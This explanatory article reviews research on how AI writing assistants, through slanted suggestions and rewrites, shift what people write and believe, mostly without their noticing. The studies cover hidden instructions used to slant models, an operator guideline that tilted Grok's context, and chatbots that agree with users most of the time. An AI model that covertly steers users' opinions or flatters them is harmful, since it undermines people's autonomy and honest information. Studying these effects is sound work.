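# How AI writing assistants influence beliefs and expression without intent, and how this differs from manipulation

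## What unintended influence is and where it comes from

A writing assistant is an AI system that completes, rephrases, corrects or drafts text for a person who will present it as their own. Most people encounter one inside another product, such as an email program, word processor, chatbot or social media site. It mostly helps with language, but it can also change the content. An assistant can turn a cautious sentence into a confident one or supply an argument the writer had not considered, and the writer may publish (and perhaps believe) something slightly different from what they started with.

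Unintended influence is a change in expression or belief that an assistant causes without any developer, operator or system aiming for it. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The operator builds the model into a product and writes its standing instructions. One company can be both. Deliberate manipulation requires someone, or arguably the system itself, to seek the influence by bypassing or exploiting the target's reasoning.

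*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an imagined case. A person who leans mildly in favour of AI in schools drafts a post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." Before publishing, they click a button marked "Improve my post". The new version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI", promises to revolutionise education for every student, and ends with an exclamation mark. The writer finds it more engaging and posts it. The rewrite has removed the "might" and turned an observation into a call to embrace AI, though the writer asked for neither change. LinkedIn offered a real post-improvement feature for more than two years, and dropped it shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper.

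### Forms of assistance and how many people use them

The schools post is an example of rewriting, in which the writer hands over a finished text and gets a new version back. An inline suggestion appears at the cursor while the person is still typing and continues their sentence. They can accept, edit or ignore it. In drafting from notes, the writer supplies a few points and the assistant writes nearly all the sentences. In a chat, people may ask only for advice, such as which arguments to use or whether a paragraph is convincing, and then write every word themselves.

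These forms differ in what the writer can compare the output with. Someone who clicks "improve" can compare the result with their original. Someone who has the assistant draft from notes has no earlier text of their own, and someone who accepts an inline suggestion may never know how they would have ended the sentence.

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,147 adult US citizens about their writing. Of those who used AI to write, 50% used it to generate ideas, 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases, 35% to write parts of a document and 33% to revise whole documents. Only 8% had it write documents that they sent unedited. YouGov's list of seven uses did not include accepting suggestions that appear as you type, so people who use AI only through an email program that finishes their sentences may well have counted themselves as non-users.

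In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 51% of American adults said they never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025, and 17% said they do so at least weekly, up from 12%. Fewer people report using it for specific writing tasks. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April, 24% had used AI to draft or proofread written content and 20% to write an email, while 52% said they would not consider using it for an email.

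ChatGPT nonetheless has 1.2 billion active users worldwide, according to an OpenAI product lead cited in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Writing remains one of its three leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). The most detailed account of what people ask it to do when they write is an older study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, which includes translation and critique as well as editing. So the usual writing request looks more like the schools post than like a student ordering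 an essay, because the user supplies a text that often already contains a position.

Some of what AI writing assistants produce is published online. Chavda and four colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran a detection model over 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). This kind of detector picks up habits of phrasing, so it can't show whether the assistant changed the point a writer was making.

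### How a slant gets into an ordinary assistant

An ordinary assistant, meaning one that nobody has instructed to favour a view, can still have a slant because of how developers make it.

A language model takes in a string of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, for every token, a unit that averages about three-quarters of an English word.) To write, the system picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the step. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word, over and over, across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the words that really came next become more probable. This yields a good predictor and a poor helper. In post-training, the developer teaches it to give good answers, partly by having it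 imitate model answers and partly by preference training, which goes roughly like this:

1. People rate or compare answers to the same request.
2. A second model learns to predict those ratings, so that it can grade answers without a person present.
3. The first model produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training program shifts the first model's weights towards whatever scored well.

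Developers typically add constraints against harmful answers as well.

A slant can first enter through the training texts. Suppose a sentence begins "AI in schools will". If the training texts continue such sentences with hopes more often than with fears, the model gives hopeful continuations higher probabilities, and the assistant offers them more often. The model has no neutral default to fall back on. Tsirtsis and colleagues found signs of something like this in nine ordinary models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). Although they instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of posts on contested topics, the edits tended to shift the posts towards one side, and the different families leaned in largely similar ways. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that this similarity may come from training on largely overlapping internet data.

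That is plausible, but rival developers also do post-training in similar ways, so the similarity between their models doesn't show which stage is responsible. The models' stated opinions alone don't explain the slant either. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for statements on each topic, the opinions in those statements correlated only moderately with the bias of the edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view when asked but tended to edit posts against it.

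Raters' tastes can enter through preference training. A rater comparing two versions of a post about AI in schools judges only which one reads better, and may well prefer the livelier one. If so, the grader trained on these ratings scores lively writing above hedged writing, and the assistant learns to drop words like "might" to get higher scores. Raters could also pass on their politics more directly, by marking down answers they disagree with. Constraints against harmful content might have a similar effect. If one camp in a dispute writes more angrily than the other, an assistant that tones down anger will change that camp's posts more. All of this is inferred from how the training works, and there is less evidence for it than for the other routes. How much of the slant in ordinary editing comes from raters is an open question.

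The operator's standing instructions come last, and they are the easiest part to inspect and change. They are usually a system prompt, text that the operator's software sends to the model with every request. In the schools case, the writer only clicked a button, and the operator's wording behind it determined what "improve" meant. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how much such wording can affect edits by putting statements of ideology at the start of the system prompt to slant the assistants. The bias of the edits shifted predictably. On abortion, a lean in favour weakened, and even reversed, as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

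An operator's instruction can also slant a model's output without mentioning a side. On the social network X, a feature called "Explain this post" has the model Grok add context to other people's posts. The feature helps readers, so it isn't a writing assistant, but the same mechanism applies to writing assistants. Tsirtsis and colleagues had Grok explain posts about abortion using X's published instructions. The context it generated agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and they traced the difference to a single guideline from X. Finding the guideline that causes a slant is a real improvement over guessing about training data, but it doesn't reveal why X wrote the guideline.

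### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

When the writer accepts the new version of the schools post, at least four things may have changed. Readers can easily mistake a study that measures one of these changes for evidence about another.

Researchers can establish that the wording has changed by comparing the two texts, but the change may be harmless. Correcting a comma, for example, alters the text without changing the point.

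The expressed opinion, meaning the position that the text conveys, has moved from mild to strong support. To measure this shift in meaning, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a set of trained classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtract the original's score from the edited version's. One post is not enough to tell whether the assistant makes all opinions more emphatic or moves them in one direction, and the word "improve" on the button is compatible with either. If the assistant makes every post more emphatic, a mild opponent of AI in schools gets back a fierce attack, and the opponent's and supporter's shifts roughly cancel out. If it softens the opponent's post and strengthens the supporter's, both move the same way, and the assistant has a directional bias.

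The held opinion is what the writer reports when asked directly, apart from the text. It may not have changed. A person can accept a sentence because it sounds good or because they are in a hurry, and still think that AI in schools might be useful. To find out whether the opinion changed, a researcher has to ask the writer and compare the answer with those of people who wrote without the assistant. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with inline suggestions, distinguishes the two kinds of opinion in its review of earlier work, which found that biased models can shift both the opinions writers convey in their text and their attitudes afterwards.

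Finally, readers may see the writer differently. They may think the author of the schools post is an enthusiast, and perhaps also more confident or better educated than they would have thought otherwise. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic difference in how readers perceive writers and their opinions, caused by the writers' use of AI. By that definition, a heavy rewrite causes no distortion if readers form the same impression they would have formed without it, while a light edit that only removes the word "might" may distort a good deal.

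### Whose intent is in question

Influence may be unintended by the developer, the operator, the system or the user, so calling it "unintended" requires saying which of them didn't intend it. The same two versions of the schools post could result from quite different sets of intentions.

Suppose the operator's instruction says only to make posts clearer and more engaging. The developer wanted a helpful model, the operator wanted people to post more, and the writer wanted a better sentence. None of them aimed to increase support for AI in schools, so that influence is unintended. If the operator instead sells teaching software and tells the model to present AI in education favourably, the operator intends the influence, though the developer still doesn't. The model could produce identical text in both cases, so the writer can't tell from the post whether the influence was intended. If the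 writer asks for more enthusiasm, the stronger wording is their own choice, and any effect on readers is ordinary persuasion with a tool. But if the writer's own opinion later drifts to match the post, nobody intended that change.

It is harder to say whether the system itself intends its influence. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) argues that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, and uses YouTube's recommender as its example. The recommender maximises engagement, so the extra time people spend on the site is no accident, though the software "wants" this only metaphorically. Similarly, if a writing assistant's grader rewarded lively prose, the assistant's liveliness would be non-accidental without being intentional. Its slant on AI in schools would be a by-product of optimising for liveliness. Philosophers disagree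 about whether an optimisation target amounts to an aim, and whether manipulation requires an aim at all.

An operator may learn that its button pushes posts towards one side and leave the button as it is. On the working definition, the influence is still unintended, because foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it, but the operator can no longer claim ignorance. Existing risk categories do not fit such cases especially well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "Influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, and "Risks to human autonomy" separately, among systemic risks. The schools post involves an ordinary assistant and no malicious user, so it fits better under autonomy.

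The distinction also affects how to read experiments. In many of the best-known ones, researchers instruct the assistant to argue for one side so that any effect will be large enough to detect. The researcher, standing in for an operator, therefore intends the influence. The results can show how a slanted assistant affects writers, including those who never notice the slant. Only studies of the assistants people use every day can show whether those have a slant of comparable strength.

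## Experiments on whether assistants change what people believe

The best evidence that an assistant can change a writer's opinion as well as their text comes from a 2023 experiment on inline suggestions and a larger follow-up from March 2026. Both used slanted assistants.

### A post about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration that a writing assistant can change what people believe. They asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and 491 had one slanted against it.

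The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear at the cursor, as if being typed. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the software inserted a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. GPT-3 still followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of a sample of sentences that came entirely from suggestions supported the intended side.

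Five hundred independent judges then labelled the posts sentence by sentence, as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence as −1 for bad, +1 for good and 0 for anything else. On that scale each assistant moved the average by about 0.29, an effect size of d = 0.5. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.5 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other.)

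To measure what participants believed, as opposed to what they wrote, Jakesch and colleagues surveyed them after they had finished writing. The main question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" It didn't come straight after the writing task, so that people would be less likely to answer with the experiment in mind. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. On the bell-curve reading, the average user was further towards the assistant's side than about 58% of the control group. Beliefs moved less than half as much as the posts did, so anyone judging the writers by their posts would overestimate how much their beliefs had changed.

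Part of the shift in the posts came from haste. The gap from the control group was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But few people just accepted one suggestion after another. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

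Most participants didn't notice the slant in the assistant's suggestions. When the suggestions matched the writer's view, 10% disputed that they were "balanced and reasonable". When they opposed the writer's view, 30% disputed this, but more than half still called them balanced. Only about a third of the people whose views matched the suggestions, and a fifth of the others, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

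Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' opinions before the task, because they worried that people who had just stated a position would feel bound to defend it. Instead they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and even those recollections differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but that comparison can't show that any one person changed their mind.

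### Five more topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) filled that gap in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Attitudes in the survey again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were again unaware that the assistant was slanted or that it had influenced them. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports the same shift in what participants wrote. This is a bigger and better test than the social media experiment, but four of the six researchers worked on both, so an independent replication would still be useful.

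Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the set-up for the science news site PsyPost. In one experiment 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some had suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of testing, and a control group had none. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics. By Dolan's account, users of the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a five-point scale. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the same figure and explains the scale: 1 meant no, 3 "not sure" and 5 yes. Half a point would take an average person from "not sure" halfway to the next step. (Without the spread of the answers there's no converting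 this into a d to set beside the earlier 0.22.)

The other experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News, a participant writing on whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This time the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier. Dolan reports that users of the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and that the control group did not.

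Many people have entrenched views on the death penalty, but few do on social media, which is partly why Jakesch and colleagues had chosen that topic. They left open whether the effect would hold on a subject where many people have entrenched views.

In their experiment on testing, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also examined whether people changed their minds simply because the assistant showed them arguments, some of them new. A third group read the assistant's arguments in a fixed list, then wrote unaided. The list had less influence than the live suggestions did, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the slanted viewpoints into their own writing.

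That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. People read a list at the top of the page once, before they start writing, while inline suggestions keep appearing and respond to the sentence in progress. The suggestions' extra influence might come from repetition or good timing as much as from the act of writing.

Roughly 30% of the participants with the assistant in the testing experiment accepted no suggested words, and Dolan writes that attitudes shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci makes a weaker claim in the same article: "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean only that the average shifted with these participants counted in. A shift among them as a group would be striking, because they probably started further from the assistant's position than the other participants did. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people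 accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant. Writing could still have contributed to such a shift, since a person can ignore a suggested sentence and still take up its idea in their own words, as the interviews and logs in *Reactive Writers* suggest.

### Warnings that made no difference

In the four-topic experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and debriefed others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "and nothing helped."

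The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. One possible reason for the difference, which the experiments weren't designed to test, is that misinformation warnings lead people to doubt a factual claim, which they can then reject. A suggestion such as the one about the Eighth Amendment is an argument that a reasonable person might make. People who know the assistant leans one way may still find the argument good, and the warning doesn't help them judge how much to discount it or what the assistant left out. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear in the moment, next to the slanted suggestion.

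Labels for readers seem to do no better. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tests a remedy that the EU's AI Act and proposed American laws rely on. Warnings are even less likely to help with ordinary assistants, because an operator who never chose a side may not know there is anything to warn about, whereas an experimenter who has slanted the assistant can at least tell people that it is biased.

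### Do the answers show real belief?

The shifts in opinion probably don't come mainly from participants guessing what the researchers hope to find and answering accordingly, as people in experiments sometimes do. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants in the social media experiment what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it concerned attitudes to social media or the use of writing assistants. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the key question among unrelated ones. Telling participants that the assistant was biased also gave them a strong hint about the study's purpose, which they could have used to play along or to resist, yet they shifted about as much as those who weren't warned.

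The timing of the surveys is a more serious problem. In both projects people answered within minutes of writing. A person who has just spent five sentences defending standardised tests may give a matching answer for the sake of consistency. Williams-Ceci named three candidate mechanisms to Dolan:

- People adjust their stated attitude to fit what they wrote, to escape the discomfort of a mismatch (cognitive dissonance).
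- People without a firm view infer it from what they see themselves writing (self-perception).
- The assistant's arguments are simply fresher in memory when the question comes (biased scanning).

The experiments can't separate these explanations, which would have different consequences for how long the shift lasts. If the arguments are just fresh in people's minds, it could fade within days. If people have come to see themselves as supporters of testing, it might last longer. No one has followed up with these participants after weeks or months to find out. Jakesch and colleagues judged the change in their participants "likely transient". But each participant used the assistant for a single session, while real users come back to the same one every day. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

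Jakesch and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and paid them $1.50 for a task that took six minutes on average. Six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had a degree. Paid writers with nothing at stake have a reason to rush, and the rushed posts showed the largest shifts. A person writing to their school board about testing would presumably resist the assistant's influence more. But many ordinary users turn to an assistant because they are in a hurry and don't much care about the text, so the setting is less artificial than it looks. The exact size of the effect is probably the finding least likely to hold in other settings.

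### From slanted assistants to ordinary ones

The two projects are good evidence that writing with slanted suggestions can change what people believe on several topics, at least for a few minutes and mostly without their noticing. Naaman called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News, and the word has some basis here because someone chose which side the suggestions would favor.

Bhat and three colleagues also used a slanted assistant in *Reactive Writers*, but they argue that ordinary products can influence writers through the same mechanism. Even an assistant that avoids politics must choose which framings and examples to offer, and a writer reads and weighs a suggestion in the same way whether or not its slant is deliberate. Their account of the process seems right, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect, which presumably depends on how lopsided the suggestions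 are.

In the social media experiment, 86% of the suggestions favoured the intended side and at most a few per cent opposed it, a difference of roughly 80 percentage points. An ordinary assistant might lean only 55 to 45, a difference of 10 points. If influence shrinks in proportion, which nobody has measured, a rough calculation puts the effect on people's opinions at about d = 0.025, down from about 0.2. An experiment would need some 25,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A study with 1,500 participants would be too small to detect it, so finding no effect in such a study would not rule it out.

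Jakesch and colleagues also had to force GPT-3 to keep to one position, because it otherwise tended to continue in the direction the writer had taken. An ordinary inline assistant may therefore strengthen whatever view the writer already holds, instead of pulling everyone towards one side.

A direct test would ask people for their opinions on contested topics before and after they wrote about them, either alone or with an ordinary assistant. No such experiment appears to have been published yet. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions before writing about them, then worked with text from ordinary models. A second rating afterwards, compared with ratings from people who wrote alone, would provide the missing measurement. For now, the closest evidence comes from people who chatted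 with ordinary models or read their output.

### Chatting with ordinary models

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered US voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected presidential candidates, in five exchanges with one of three chatbots. The models (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo) had no instructions to persuade anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden in conversation. A control group of 240 wrote down their thoughts on political topics without AI. The chatbot users divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation. Compared with the control group, they moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model. Voters who started out neutral moved most, from 50 to 54.2 on average, and Biden's existing supporters didn't move.

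This may well be unintended influence, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models' slant, as Potter and colleagues acknowledge. The control group also differed from the others in everything else that comes with a conversation, including new facts and a polite partner. Neutral voters moved further towards Biden when the replies were more favourable to him, but the models adapted to the person they were talking to, so a neutral voter who was already warming to Biden may have drawn more favourable replies. Trump supporters showed no reliable relationship of this kind, and some became more hostile to Biden because they found the chatbot so one-sided.

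Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached a different result. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a language model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. Conversations in which the model had been explicitly told to argue one side account for this effect, moving attitudes by more than 10 points relative to conversations without such an instruction. When the models had no such instruction, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasion. Their margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful, which makes this much stronger evidence than a null result with a wide margin of error.

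The models evidently had a measurable political lean, even though the people who chatted with them kept about the same views. Aldahoul and colleagues also gave language models questions from a large US election survey, and every model they tested scored on the Democratic side of the scale. In three model families, they compared the version that had only been through pre-training with the finished one. The pre-trained versions mostly scored near the political centre and the finished ones close to strong Democrats. This is good evidence that post-training is the main source of the lean in stated opinions, at least in those families, though stated opinions are only a moderate guide to how a model edits other people's posts.

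The two studies used different models, and one measured support for a candidate while the other measured attitudes to a policy, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Still, the result from Aldahoul and colleagues deserves more weight on the narrow question, because they compared steered and unsteered conversations directly.

Their result has a blind spot, which matters because chatbots tend to agree with people. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. Some used an ordinary version, with no instruction about its manner, and the rest used versions told to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. With the ordinary version, people changed their opinion rating in 37.7% of discussions and moved further from the neutral point in 28.3%. In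 separate tests, this version agreed with a user's stated views between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

An assistant like that could harden opinions on both sides, and a study looking for an average shift towards the model's own position would report nothing. But Naveed and Fain had no group that went without AI, and some people give a different answer whenever a survey asks the same question twice. How often people changed their ratings also didn't differ significantly between the four versions. With the objective one, 19.0% of discussions ended further from neutral, which fits the idea that agreement hardens opinions, but Naveed and Fain give this only as a description of their sample. (They ran a writing study as well, on complaint emails about headphones and noisy neighbours, where there wasn't much of an opinion to change.)

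### Reading an ordinary model's history summaries

The clearest evidence that an ordinary model can change opinions comes from people reading its text. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a preregistered experiment published in PNAS Nexus, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which produced one set with no political instruction and two with deliberate framing, one liberal and one conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

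| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | d = 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | d = 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | d = −0.13 |

The unslanted summaries made opinions slightly more liberal, half as much as the deliberately liberal ones did. This effect was statistically significant across all readers. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect within each group, so the overall finding is fragile.

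The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two texts left readers with different opinions, but it can't show which text was closer to neutral. Readers of a history summary also know that the words are someone else's. People writing with an assistant put their own name to the words, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues think gives suggestions their extra force. If they are right, an ordinary slant could influence writers more than readers. However, people in this experiment read whole summaries by GPT-4o, while an inline assistant offers a sentence or two that the writer can ignore.

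## How suggestions change the process of writing

An inline suggestion can appear while the writer is still working out what to say. It can therefore shift the writer's opinion by changing which points they think of, even if it contains no argument against that opinion.

Research on this usually starts from a model of writing that John Hayes and Linda Flower published in 1980. They divided writing into planning, putting ideas into words, and reviewing, and treated these as processes that interact. Hayes kept revising the model for three decades. He and his colleagues added the physical act of writing only in 2001, as Hayes explains in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), because they had assumed that adults do it automatically. The later version has four processes:

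- The proposer comes up with ideas.
- The translator turns the ideas into language.
- The transcriber gets the language onto the page or screen.
- The evaluator judges what the other three produce.

Suppose someone is writing about whether social media is good for society. Without an assistant, they might remember a friend they made online, put the thought into a sentence, type it and read it back. If the assistant first suggests "Social media helps people stay in touch across the world", it has supplied both the idea and the wording. The writer only has to judge the sentence and can press tab instead of typing it.

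Hayes mentions David Galbraith's suggestion that dispositions people have never expressed can surface during translation, as they put ideas into words. If that is right, people with half-formed views partly find out what they think by looking for the words. Losing the translation step may therefore matter, because a suggestion supplies the words before they have looked for them.

Suggestions seem to displace some of these steps more easily than others. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 amateur writers in India to review two films each, thinking aloud as they typed. For the second review, the writers had suggestions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had slanted with further training on either favourable or hostile film reviews. One writer saw a suggestion that the writing in the film was pretty good, disagreed,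 but kept the topic and wrote that the writing was weird. Another had started a sentence about the protagonists when the assistant suggested that they "were different from each other". The writer built the sentence around that contrast, and said later that they would otherwise have given a general description.

Bhat and colleagues saw writers sometimes replace their own wording with the assistant's, but they didn't see anyone abandon an idea they already had. The suggested ideas filled gaps or added to the writers' own. These writers had just watched and rated a film, so they had plenty to say. Someone asked about social media or fracking without preparation probably has more gaps to fill.

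### From generating to judging

In *Reactive Writers*, 19 people in the US and UK wrote about social media with a slanted assistant like the one Jakesch and colleagues used. Right afterwards, each watched a replay of their session with an interviewer, who paused it when suggestions appeared and asked what they had been thinking.

Many participants said the suggestions interrupted them. They would stop typing to compose the next thought, and the pause would trigger a suggestion. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. They then checked whether they agreed with the sentence, which takes less effort than coming up with one. If they accepted it, they often reworded it or added an example from their own life, but usually kept the main idea.

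Some participants accepted points they hadn't planned to make because they saw nothing wrong with them. One kept sentences because they didn't contradict anything he or she had planned to say. Another had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Each of those sentences may well be worth accepting. But the writer judges them one at a time and never sees the points the assistant didn't offer, so a series of reasonable decisions can produce a lopsided essay.

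Some people resisted the suggestions. One, a trained writer, typed fast to keep them from appearing. Others argued against suggestions they disliked, but the suggestions still determined what they argued about.

Participants nonetheless felt in full control, because they could always reject or change a suggestion. One denied having been influenced because they had rejected some suggestions. Another saw in the replay that they had drifted from a neutral position, and was fine with it. Feeling in control helps explain why so few people in the belief experiments noticed the assistant's influence, though it may not amount to autonomy.

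Interviews like these show what the process can look like, and the replays make the accounts more trustworthy than unaided memory, but they can't show how common the process is. To examine that, *Reactive Writers* uses logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 829 with a slanted assistant and 462 without. The logs come from Jakesch and colleagues' social media experiment, so they help explain its result but don't replicate it.

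The timings fit the interviews. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, yet finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, compared with 72 seconds in a simulation based on the control group's natural pauses. They presumably spent the extra time, nearly 40 seconds in a task of about four minutes, reading suggestions and deciding what to do with them.

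### How suggested topics reach the essay

The researchers also used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. When they counted only the words writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would have raised a topic anyway, an odds ratio of 3.97 increases that share to about 50%, and one of 1.65 increases it to about 29%. Each suggestion on a topic was also associated with 4.43 more words about it in the final essay, 1.95 of them typed by the writer.

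These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it bases its suggestions on what the person has already written. Someone who has begun a paragraph on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, and would have kept writing about it anyway. *Reactive Writers* acknowledges that its analysis isn't strictly causal.

Comparing the groups avoids this problem because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays. So the suggestions changed what people wrote about. It is less certain how much they changed the text people typed themselves, and some of that text may only continue a sentence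 the writer had accepted.

An ordinary inline assistant would presumably interrupt people in much the same way, and they would still be tempted to settle for a good enough sentence. But *Reactive Writers* limits its strongest conclusions to slanted assistants.

### Less effort, and a disputed brain study

Writing should take less mental effort if people judge sentences instead of producing them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers who often used ordinary AI tools reported less effort and a shift from "doing" to "overseeing".

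Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for the same thing in brain activity. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the ChatGPT group used an ordinary version running on GPT-4o, and participants had 20 minutes to answer questions like those in American college admission tests. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

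Brain connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related, was strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they switched to writing unaided, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had written without tools from the start.

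The EEG results are weak evidence. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but by the same formula even the usual 80% chance would take roughly 100. They also object that:

- Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they chose them or corrected for their number.
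- A "significant connection" in the study is a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such links doesn't measure how active a brain was overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group.
- The paper gives the results on quoting in the fourth session in one direction in one place and in the opposite direction in another.

The 18 participants in the fourth session were rewriting essays on topics they had already covered, a further weakness that the neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out to Scientific American. Kosmyna told the magazine that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deeper engagement or inefficient thinking. In an online *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb".

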